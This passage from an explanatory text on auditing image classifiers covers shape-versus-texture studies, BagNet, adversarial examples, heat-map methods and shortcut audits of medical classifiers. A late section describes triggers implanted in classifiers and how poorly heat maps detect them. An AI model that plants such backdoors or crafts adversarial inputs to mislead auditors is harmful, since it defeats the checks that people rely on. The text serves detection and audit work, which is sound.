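Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). To check the textbook hierarchy of edges, parts and whole objects, they used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object, such as a cat, with the texture of another, such as an elephant.

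The test images combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 everyday categories. All four networks in the study classified every original picture correctly. A procedure called style transfer merged the objects with the textures. To give a cat the texture of elephant skin, for example, it adjusted an image until, in a separate network, the activations at each position resembled those for the cat and the correlations between channels, averaged over all positions, resembled those for the elephant skin. Averaging discards the layout, so only the texture of the elephant skin carries over. The procedure produced 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 images whose two categories were the same.

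Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers/(shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9 per cent for following shape over texture. AlexNet scored 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) contains the curve detectors and the car circuit, so a network can have features for shapes and still usually follow the texture when the two disagree.

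Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the label in these images, but the outlines mostly survive. The network's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. It also classified images more accurately under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, but not under blurring. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 82.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4 per cent by the same measure on the stylised ones.

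The network's design was the same in both cases, so the bias toward texture must have come from the training images. ResNet-50 can classify by shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to encourage this.

### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how little shape the task requires. They altered ResNet-50 so that no unit could receive information from more than a small square of the image. The resulting classifier, BagNet, works in three steps:

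1. For each patch of, say, 33 by 33 pixels, compute a list of 2,048 activations.
2. Turn each list into one score per class with a single linear layer.
3. Average the scores over all patches, and choose the class with the highest average.

BagNet averages the evidence from image patches regardless of their position, so its output does not depend on whether a wheel is below a window. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete one. Yet with 33-pixel patches, each about 2 per cent of the image's area, the correct label was among its top five for 87.6 per cent of photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's.

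The patches with the highest scores show what BagNet relied on. It recognised flamingos by their beaks and typewriters by their keys. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding one up. BagNet's success shows that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without assembling parts into a whole. It is not evidence that classifiers don't detect parts, since many of these cues have ordinary names.

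An ordinary network might still combine distant parts of an image. To test this, Brendel and Bethge masked patches of a photograph one at a time, then all together, and compared the sum of the separate drops in the class score with the drop from masking them all. For BagNet, the two are equal if the patches are far enough apart. They were also nearly equal for VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. The difference was larger for deeper and more accurate networks, so these networks combine distant parts in some way that BagNet cannot. The test does not show whether the combination is anything like a shape.

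BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70.0 per cent when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0 per cent when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. Stylising therefore removes most of the very local information, as Geirhos and colleagues had intended.

### Removing one cue at a time

Both studies are now historical, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the first one's conclusion. Their main objection is that a conflict measures preference, whereas the question is what a classifier depends on. It might follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues disagree, yet rely mostly on the other in ordinary photographs. They also criticise how the experiment was carried out:

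- The transferred textures carried colour and pieces of outline with them.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from all positions received far more of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Signs of the second problem had already appeared in the original study. When Geirhos and colleagues filled a silhouette with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar result for the standard images, where masking the background texture raised the shape-bias scores even though the shapes had not changed.

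Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape, the overall outline, by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the form of the parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The people chose from written category names, and each person saw only one version of any photograph.

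The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
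| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The two ResNet-50 rows support the claim about training, because both networks have the same design.

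The comparison between cues is less reliable because the alterations were not equally strong. By the study's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18 per cent of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffling simply because the shuffling removed more.

Shuffling also damages texture where the tiles meet. A 6 by 6 grid divides a 224-pixel image into tiles about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2 per cent of BagNet's 33-pixel patches would lie entirely within one tile. The rest would contain a seam. Even a classifier that ignored layout might therefore do badly. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the tiles introduce artificial blocks, and that modern training sometimes includes similar alterations, which could give networks trained that way an advantage.

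Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", though every bottle in it has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same information local shape. Both sets of results, like BagNet's, are consistent with the idea that a basic ResNet-50 depends heavily on details a few dozen pixels across. Neither suggests that it depends mainly on the outline of the whole object.

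### Natural, medical and satellite images

The important cue also varies with the task. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-50 on five collections each of natural, medical and satellite images. To compare results across collections, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1.

On natural images, disrupting shape reduced accuracy the most. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88 per cent lost more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, whose repeated patterns one would expect to matter more than their outlines.

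Medical classifiers depended more on colour. Removing it greatly reduced accuracy on most of the collections, though not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Colour is a legitimate sign in stained tissue and skin disease, but the test cannot show whether a classifier uses it that way or as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task. Satellite classifiers relied most on texture, and they also lost accuracy without colour. Fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns from above, so a person might well use texture to recognise them too.

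These differences weaken the case for one natural list of subtasks for image classification. For example, a satellite classifier that ignores outlines may be using the same features an expert would choose.

### Replies and newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the cue-conflict images are flawed but think the 2025 replacement is flawed too, partly because it does not fully account for fine texture. They found that networks' success with the shape cue in the original images correlated with their success with edge drawings, but not with silhouettes. A high shape-bias score may therefore reflect sensitivity to local edges more than to whole outlines.

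The formula for shape bias also does not measure how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent scores 80 per cent, and so does one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent. The score also depends on which labels are allowed. On average, convolutional networks named the shape in 4 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent when any ImageNet label was allowed. With only a preselected set of labels, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Putting those averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, for the same networks and images.

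Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of images from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score, calculated separately for shape and texture, is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking, so a label in fourth place counts as 0.25. The new images were clearer to people. Agreement between 88 participants, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the old images. Convolutional networks put the correct label first for 46 per cent of the shape images and 63 per cent of the texture images. This gap does not measure a preference for texture over shape, because the two kinds of image show different categories.

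Newer models behave more like people on several of these tests. In the table above, CLIP comes closest to the human figures, and Burgert and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained on captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) offers some support, as it found that guidance from language made classifiers rely more on shape on a small cue-conflict set. But DeiT comes close to CLIP without captions, so language can't be the only way to get human-like results. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also attributes such results to a change in training, modelled on how human vision develops.

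*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested shape recognition more directly, in models that take images and answer in words. The models did much better with the shapes of familiar objects than with abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect with both. A model that first identified an object's shape and then looked up its name should also be able to recognise a shape that has no name. The weaker results on abstract shapes therefore suggest that these models lack a general step for identifying shape. However, the models also have to process a question and produce an answer, so part of the difficulty may lie outside their vision.

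### Changes too small to see

The tests so far alter cues that people can see and name. An adversarial example instead contains a change that people hardly notice but that makes a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The usual way to make an adversarial example resembles feature visualisation, except that the attacker starts from a real photograph, raises the score for a wrong class and keeps the total change below a small limit.

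*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such errors often come from patterns that really predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated them as glitches. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the paper calls a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) over images x is positive, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust otherwise.

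A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that photographs of cats contain a chequered pattern too faint for people to see, half a brightness level strong on a scale of 255, and photographs of dogs contain its negative. A unit with a weight for every pixel could separate the two classes well by averaging over all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, which would cancel out most other variation. But changing each pixel by one level in the right direction would turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern, so the unit would indicate a dog even though the picture would look the same to a person.

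To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on labels that looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "every dog becomes a cat".
3. Alter the image very slightly until the classifier assigns it to the new class.
4. Replace the original label with the new class. A person now sees a dog labelled "cat".
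5. Train a second network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the second network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless, the second network would have learned nothing useful about cats. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

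| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result in the last row is the most convincing, even though its accuracy is the lowest. With random labels, the alterations could add traces of visible features that help the second network a little, as Gabriel Goh showed. With the fixed rule, visible features indicate the wrong class, so a network that learned what the "cats" in its training set looked like would classify real dogs as cats and score below 10 per cent.

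The same idea helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images, as expected if the networks shared non-robust features.

Eric Wallace, who commented on the work, objected that the second network was simply copying what the first had learned, which had leaked into the new labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information. The reply seems right, at least for the fixed rule. A stronger qualification is that not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran made some from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and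 *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights.

### Invisible features and explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people while a network relies on non-robust features. This matters for feature visualisation, where researchers use regularisers to remove static. If some of that static is a pattern the network uses, the regularisers hide it.

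The conclusion goes a little too far, because people may still be able to recognize a non-robust feature. A feature is non-robust if a small change can easily reverse it, whether or not anyone can name it. Faint whiskers might therefore be non-robust, while a large smear with no name might be robust. People also have some sense of how machines see adversarial images. In a study by Zhou and Firestone, participants guessed the labels that networks had given to various adversarial images more often than expected by chance. But some of those images had visible patterns, so the result doesn't show that people can see the faintest patterns.

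The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that a non-robust feature could be a real pattern, noise, or an artefact, which is a regular effect of the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A naive listener may think that the horn itself has changed, while someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the drop to calculate the train's speed. An artefact can therefore be predictive and still mislead people who do not know its origin.

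On this view, the relabelling experiment shows that the features are informative but not where they come from. The fact that adversarial examples work across networks does not establish their origin either, since networks with similar designs could share an artefact. Buckner recommends classifying non-robust features by type, finding out which designs and training settings produce them, and checking whether very different methods find the same ones. He also takes seriously the possibility that some are real patterns that humans cannot perceive, like the extra colours that many birds can see. Whether such a pattern could count as a concept is a separate question.

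### Which expected subtasks the results favour

These tests give their clearest evidence against the idea that classifiers need to recognise global shape. BagNet does well on ImageNet without it, and networks trained on ordinary photographs often classify by texture when shape and texture conflict. The shuffled images are weaker evidence than they seem, because people also kept 96.5 per cent of their accuracy with a 3 by 3 grid. Evidently many photographs contain enough detail for people to recognise the object without its complete outline. The network trained on stylised images shows that shape can become important when no easier feature predicts the label.

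There is better evidence that classifiers detect edges and small parts. The textbook account predicts intermediate features like beaks and typewriter keys, and the large drops in accuracy when images are shuffled in small pieces are consistent with classifiers needing them. It is less clear that classifiers use the arrangement of the parts. VGG-16 mostly adds up evidence from distant parts of the image, while deeper networks combine it in ways that these studies did not describe. A better test of arrangement would keep every part intact and change only its position.

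Handwritten digits have no colour and hardly any texture, so the preference for texture found in photograph classifiers is little evidence about whether Burrell's network used strokes. Non-robust features are a more general problem, because even a greyscale image can contain faint patterns that predict the label. The relabelling experiment shows that such patterns are enough for fairly accurate classification, though it does not measure how much they contribute to an ordinary network's answers. A network could detect every stroke or wheel that people expect and still base part of its score on patterns they would never notice.

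## Audits of particular classifiers

Tests with altered images show which kinds of cue classifiers depend on in general, but a hospital considering buying one classifier needs to know whether that classifier uses the evidence it is supposed to use. An audit tries to find this out, mostly by looking for shortcuts, the misleading cues that a classifier can pick up from its training data. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

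Many shortcuts are easy to name. A unit that detects rulers is as easy to understand as one that detects wheels, so a skin-cancer classifier that detects rulers has a subtask that people understand, even though a doctor would not have chosen it.

A full audit has five steps:

1. Suspect a cue. The auditor studies the training images, or asks a specialist, to find irrelevant properties that go with the label, such as the rulers beside suspicious moles.
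2. Locate it. Heat maps or descriptions of units can indicate whether the classifier responds to rulers.
3. Test it by intervention. The auditor adds a ruler to some images and removes it from others. Altering an unrelated patch of the same size provides a control.
4. Correct it, either by changing the training images and retraining or by altering the network.
5. Retest on new data, ideally from hospitals that supplied no training images, and repeat the intervention.

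Like the outcome checks that Burrell recommended, a test for rulers needs no access to the weights.

### How heat maps are computed

A heat map divides the credit for a class score among the pixels or regions of one image. Wan and colleagues call such explanations local because they cover a single prediction rather than the classifier's complete decision logic. In the formulas below, s(x) is the class score for image x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

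Gradient times input is the simplest method:

credit for pixel i = xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ

The derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score rises as the pixel gets brighter. If the score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, a pixel's credit is exactly its term in the sum. The method can fail where a score has levelled off. For example, the earlier car feature equals w + v, for wheels and windows, but never exceeds 1. When both are present, a small change in either leaves the feature at 1, so both derivatives are zero and neither part gets credit.

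Integrated gradients, the formula behind the earlier graphs of concepts, avoids this problem. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and for pixels it becomes

credit for pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂s/∂xᵢ on the straight path from x′ to x

The baseline x′ is often a black image. The credits add up to s(x) − s(x′), and the wheels and windows again get 0.5 each. The choice of baseline affects the map. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black mole would get no credit even if it was the reason for the answer.

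Grad-CAM, from a 2017 paper by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues, gives credit to positions in a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of to pixels:

credit at position p = ReLU(α₁A₁(p) + α₂A₂(p) + …)

Aₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and αₖ is the average of ∂s/∂Aₖ over all positions, which measures how strongly the score depends on that channel. Suppose there are two channels, with α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −1. A position with activations 3 and 1 gets a credit of 5. A position with activations 0 and 4 gets none, because ReLU turns −4 into 0. These maps are coarse. For a standard image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions, so each one corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. Kim and colleagues use the same weighting in the final stage of their maps, but subtract each position's average credit over all classes, so a region that supports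 every class equally gets no credit.

Masking methods need only the classifier's outputs. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko proposed one in *RISE* (2018). They cover random parts of an image thousands of times and record the class score each time:

credit at position p = average score over the masked copies in which p is visible

Such a map can make the two possible car features described earlier look the same. Suppose the masks leave the wheels visible half the time and, independently, the windows visible half the time. For the feature that requires both parts, the map gives a credit of 1/2 to the wheels and 1/4 to the background. For the feature that requires only one, it gives 1 to the wheels and 3/4 to the background. The two maps look the same because software usually stretches the colours of a heat map from its lowest value to its highest. The individual scores would distinguish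 the features, since covering the wheels alone turns off only the feature that requires both parts.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE depend only on how the score changes with the image, as do the tests with altered images. They can show where the evidence is in the image, but not what intermediate steps the network takes.

### Randomisation tests

An edge detector can outline the main object in an image without using the classifier, so a heat map with a similar outline can look convincing without explaining what the classifier learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the original network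 learned should change in both cases.

When the upper layers were randomized, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed. The values in the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps changed, but these maps could still look much like the original ones because multiplying by the pixel values leaves the input image visible in the map.

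If a method's maps stay the same after the network has lost everything it learned, an auditor can't use them to find out what the network learned. Passing the tests shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still highlight the wrong region.

A failed test can also be ambiguous. In a 2023 critique of the tests, Alexander Binder and colleagues, some of whom had developed a rival heat-map method, pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Lower-layer channels with large activations will probably still strongly affect the output, so even a correct map should change only partly.

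### What a heat map cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, raises a more basic objection to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the actual score and a baseline score, and linear if its map for the sum of two networks is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The paper proves that, for a rich enough class of networks, an auditor who uses such a method to infer how the score responds to changes in a feature may do no better than guessing.

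For example, suppose the only feature is b, the brightness of a tag in the corner of an image, from 0 to 1. One network's score is b, and another's is 3b − 2b². Both scores are 0 without the tag and 1 at full brightness, so integrated gradients gives the tag a credit of 1 in both networks. But dimming the tag slightly from full brightness lowers the first score and raises the second, whose slope there is 3 − 4 = −1. An auditor therefore cannot predict from the credit alone whether dimming the tag will raise or lower the score.

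The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that heat maps are usually wrong for the networks people train. It also does not apply to methods that lack either property, such as the plain gradient, which by definition gives the effect of a very small change. It does not affect direct tests either. Bilodeau and colleagues note that once an auditor has a definite question, running the network on many altered inputs can answer it better than a complicated heat map. In an audit, a heat map is therefore most useful for suggesting which interventions to try.

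### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of system that summarises small local patterns with a statistical formula and then learns one weighted sum per category. The two scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older system, out of 100. Over all 20 categories, the network was well ahead, at 72.12 against 59.99.

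To see what the classifiers relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the class score and passes it back through the layers:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributes to unit j. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total relevance stays the same. When the mixed bar-and-loop network is given only a loop, the contributions of p and q both pass back to the loop, which gets the correct score of 1.

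For horses, the network's heat maps highlighted the animal and its rider. The older system's maps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a text tag crediting the copyright holder. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from one photograph, the older system no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older system's answer changed to "horse". Ordinary testing had not exposed the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

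The tag can't be the whole explanation, since most horse photographs did not have one. Inspecting thousands of maps by eye is impractical, so the researchers shrank the maps and grouped similar ones by computer. They found four groups for horses. Two showed the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The third showed a horse with its rider, and the fourth showed hurdles and other show-jumping equipment.

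The same procedure exposed a shortcut in the network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded other photographs by repeating the edge pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the aeroplane score. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand, probably because a map that highlights blue around an aeroplane looks like ordinary use of the sky.

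### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020).

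DeGrave and colleagues assembled two data sets. The first combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from scientific papers and websites. The second came from a single Spanish region, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. They later discarded unsuitable views. Networks trained on the first set did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the other set, although the researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in images from one region.

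Such a drop can have other causes. Simpler networks, which might have learned fewer shortcuts, did no better at new hospitals. Doctors had diagnosed the Spanish patients by laboratory test, so some of them might have had lungs that looked normal. Counting only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap.

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here the negative training images. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease appears, but they also highlighted the edges of the images, the diaphragm and the letters that mark left and right. The team then trained a pair of image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often changed the letters and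 borders too. These changes show how the two groups of images differ, though a classifier need not use every difference.

The interventions provide firmer evidence. Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative image raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million and lowered them for the positive image by a factor of about 280. As a control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These are single examples, so they are weak evidence of a marker's typical effect.

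Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken about as well at new hospitals as at old ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a classifier that relies on it will pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, since half of that performance disappeared at the new hospitals, but they did not directly measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

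DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). Several hospitals had one of them, COVID-Net, perhaps only for research.

An auditor can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the data set contains a shortcut of that kind. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Images that match in sharpness and contrast could still differ in their markers or the patients' posture.

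### Skin classifiers, generated images and physicians

A heat map has no single spot to highlight when a cue has no particular location, such as colours that are slightly too warm across a whole photograph. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a method that can reveal such cues to examine five dermatology classifiers, whose task was to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, was published in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

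For each photograph of a spot on the skin, a generative model produced similar versions that a classifier would judge more or less likely to show melanoma. These counterfactual images show how the photograph would have to differ for the classifier's answer to change. Dermatologists compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms. The classifiers relied partly on properties that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the spot, and partly on doubtful ones, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

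Comparing two versions of a photograph can show whether the classifier responds to a mole's pigment or its redness, whereas a heat map would highlight the mole in either case. But a generator may change several properties at once when only one affects the classifier. The dermatologists can also report only what they notice and can describe, so the method would miss the faint patterns behind many adversarial examples. Once they have named a cue such as colour balance, an auditor can test it separately by shifting the colours of real photographs.

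DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, warns that medical-image AI systems are gaining approval and entering clinics while their reasoning remains opaque even to their developers. Audits of products on the market can still reveal a good deal. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe, using only its outputs. They gave it images of 130 spots with and without the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Of the 107 harmless spots, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 without ink and 58 with it.

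Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), found that disease classifiers used demographic information as a shortcut, which led to different error rates for different groups of patients. Removing the shortcut narrowed these differences on data like the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to data from other hospitals.

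### Searching the units for shortcuts

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, audit a classifier's internal features. The method, SemanticLens, lets an auditor search units by typing a phrase:

1. Collect the images that activate a unit most (30 were enough for ImageNet) and crop them to the relevant part.
2. Convert each crop into a list of numbers with CLIP, and average the lists. The average represents the unit.
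3. Convert phrases for valid and spurious concepts into lists of the same kind. For the class "ox", "curved horns" is valid and "palm tree" is spurious.
4. Calculate how similar the unit is to each phrase, and subtract its similarity to an empty phrase. The highest result in each group of phrases is the unit's valid or spurious score.
5. Use a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much the unit contributes to the class score.

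A unit with high relevance is suspicious if its spurious score is positive. If neither of its scores is positive, the auditor has to inspect it by hand.

In a version of ResNet-50, the units relevant to "ox" matched horns and rough fur, but also carts, palm trees and Indian people, since many of the training photographs showed farmers at work. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures of these background subjects with no ox. Pictures with only one of the subjects almost always had a lower ox score than a real ox photograph. When a picture contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time, though a real ox photograph would still outscore such a picture in about 91 per cent of random pairs.

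They examined 26 more classes and found relevant units for spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This may overstate the problem, because they rated each unit by its highest relevance on the test images, so a few unusual photographs could make a unit look important. The labels also come from top images and CLIP's associations, and have the weaknesses of both.

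Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16 network that separated melanoma from other skin conditions. Some units matched signs that doctors use, such as irregular streaks. Others matched red skin and plasters, which counted against melanoma, or rulers, which counted slightly in its favour. One remedy they tried was to switch off 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. The other was to retrain the network after removing the affected training images and pasting artificial rulers, plasters and similar objects onto the remaining ones at random.

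Both remedies slightly improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. But only retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to rulers, plasters or a red tint that the team added to the test images. The network without the 40 units was still highly sensitive to them, and a red tint lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20 per cent.

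An auditor who checked only the clean images would have thought both remedies worked. Some of the information about redness must have reached the output through units that nobody had labelled "red skin", as one would expect if the cue is a direction spread over many units. The loop in the mixed bar-and-loop network is spread out in this way, so that network has no loop unit to remove. A classifier built around named concepts might be easier to correct.

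### Testing the audit methods on planted faults

When an audit of a real classifier finds shortcuts, nobody knows how many others it missed. Researchers can therefore test an audit method by planting a fault in a classifier and checking whether the method finds it.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests whether explanation methods can reveal that a network relies on a spurious cue. They trained networks on X-rays and photographs of dogs in which a tag, a stripe or a blurred background went with a particular label. They then tried heat maps, concept-based methods such as TCAV, and methods that find the training images that most influenced an answer. The methods were of little use to someone who did not already know what cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, like the blur. Some heat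 maps also suggested that a network depended on a planted cue when it did not.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues tested methods for finding triggers implanted in image classifiers. A trigger is a pattern or object that makes a network give an answer the attacker has chosen, while its other answers stay normal. Most heat-map methods did no better than an edge detector at highlighting the trigger, even on images that contained it. Methods that synthesise images to reveal what drives a class score helped more, and they work without an example of the trigger. Even with the best of these methods, people failed to identify many of the triggers from the synthetic images.

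Planted faults can be harder or easier to find than natural ones. A planted trigger may never appear in ordinary photographs, so an auditor is less likely to come across it than a ruler that appears in hundreds of them. But researchers usually plant one distinct cue that determines the classifier's answer, while a natural shortcut may be weak and mixed with real evidence. An auditor therefore can't infer from a method's success rate on planted faults what share of the natural shortcuts the method has found.

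### Outputs, heat maps and internal features

How much access an auditor needs depends on whether they already suspect something.

| What the auditor examines | What it can establish | What it can miss | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
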